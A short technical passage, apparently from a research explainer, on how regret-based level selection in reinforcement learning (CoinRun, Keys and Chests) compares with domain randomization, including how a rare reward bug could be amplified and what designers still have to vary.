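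The reward must also be correct in the rare levels. This is easy in CoinRun, but designers of a more complicated task may write a reward with ordinary situations in mind and get it wrong in unusual ones. Regret-based selection could make such an error more harmful. If a bug in one maze in 1,000 rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese, it would have little influence under domain randomization. But a mouse that correctly went for the cheese would have high regret in those mazes, so a regret-based method would replay them until the mouse learned to go to the corner there.

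Regret-based methods partly answer the objection of Shah and colleagues that designers have to know what to vary. In Keys and Chests, for example, a designer randomizing by hand would have to think of varying the ratio of keys to chests. A regret-based method doesn't require this, because it selects levels where the agent loses reward, whatever the reason. But the generator or editor still has to vary that ratio at least occasionally, and the regret estimate has to reflect the loss.
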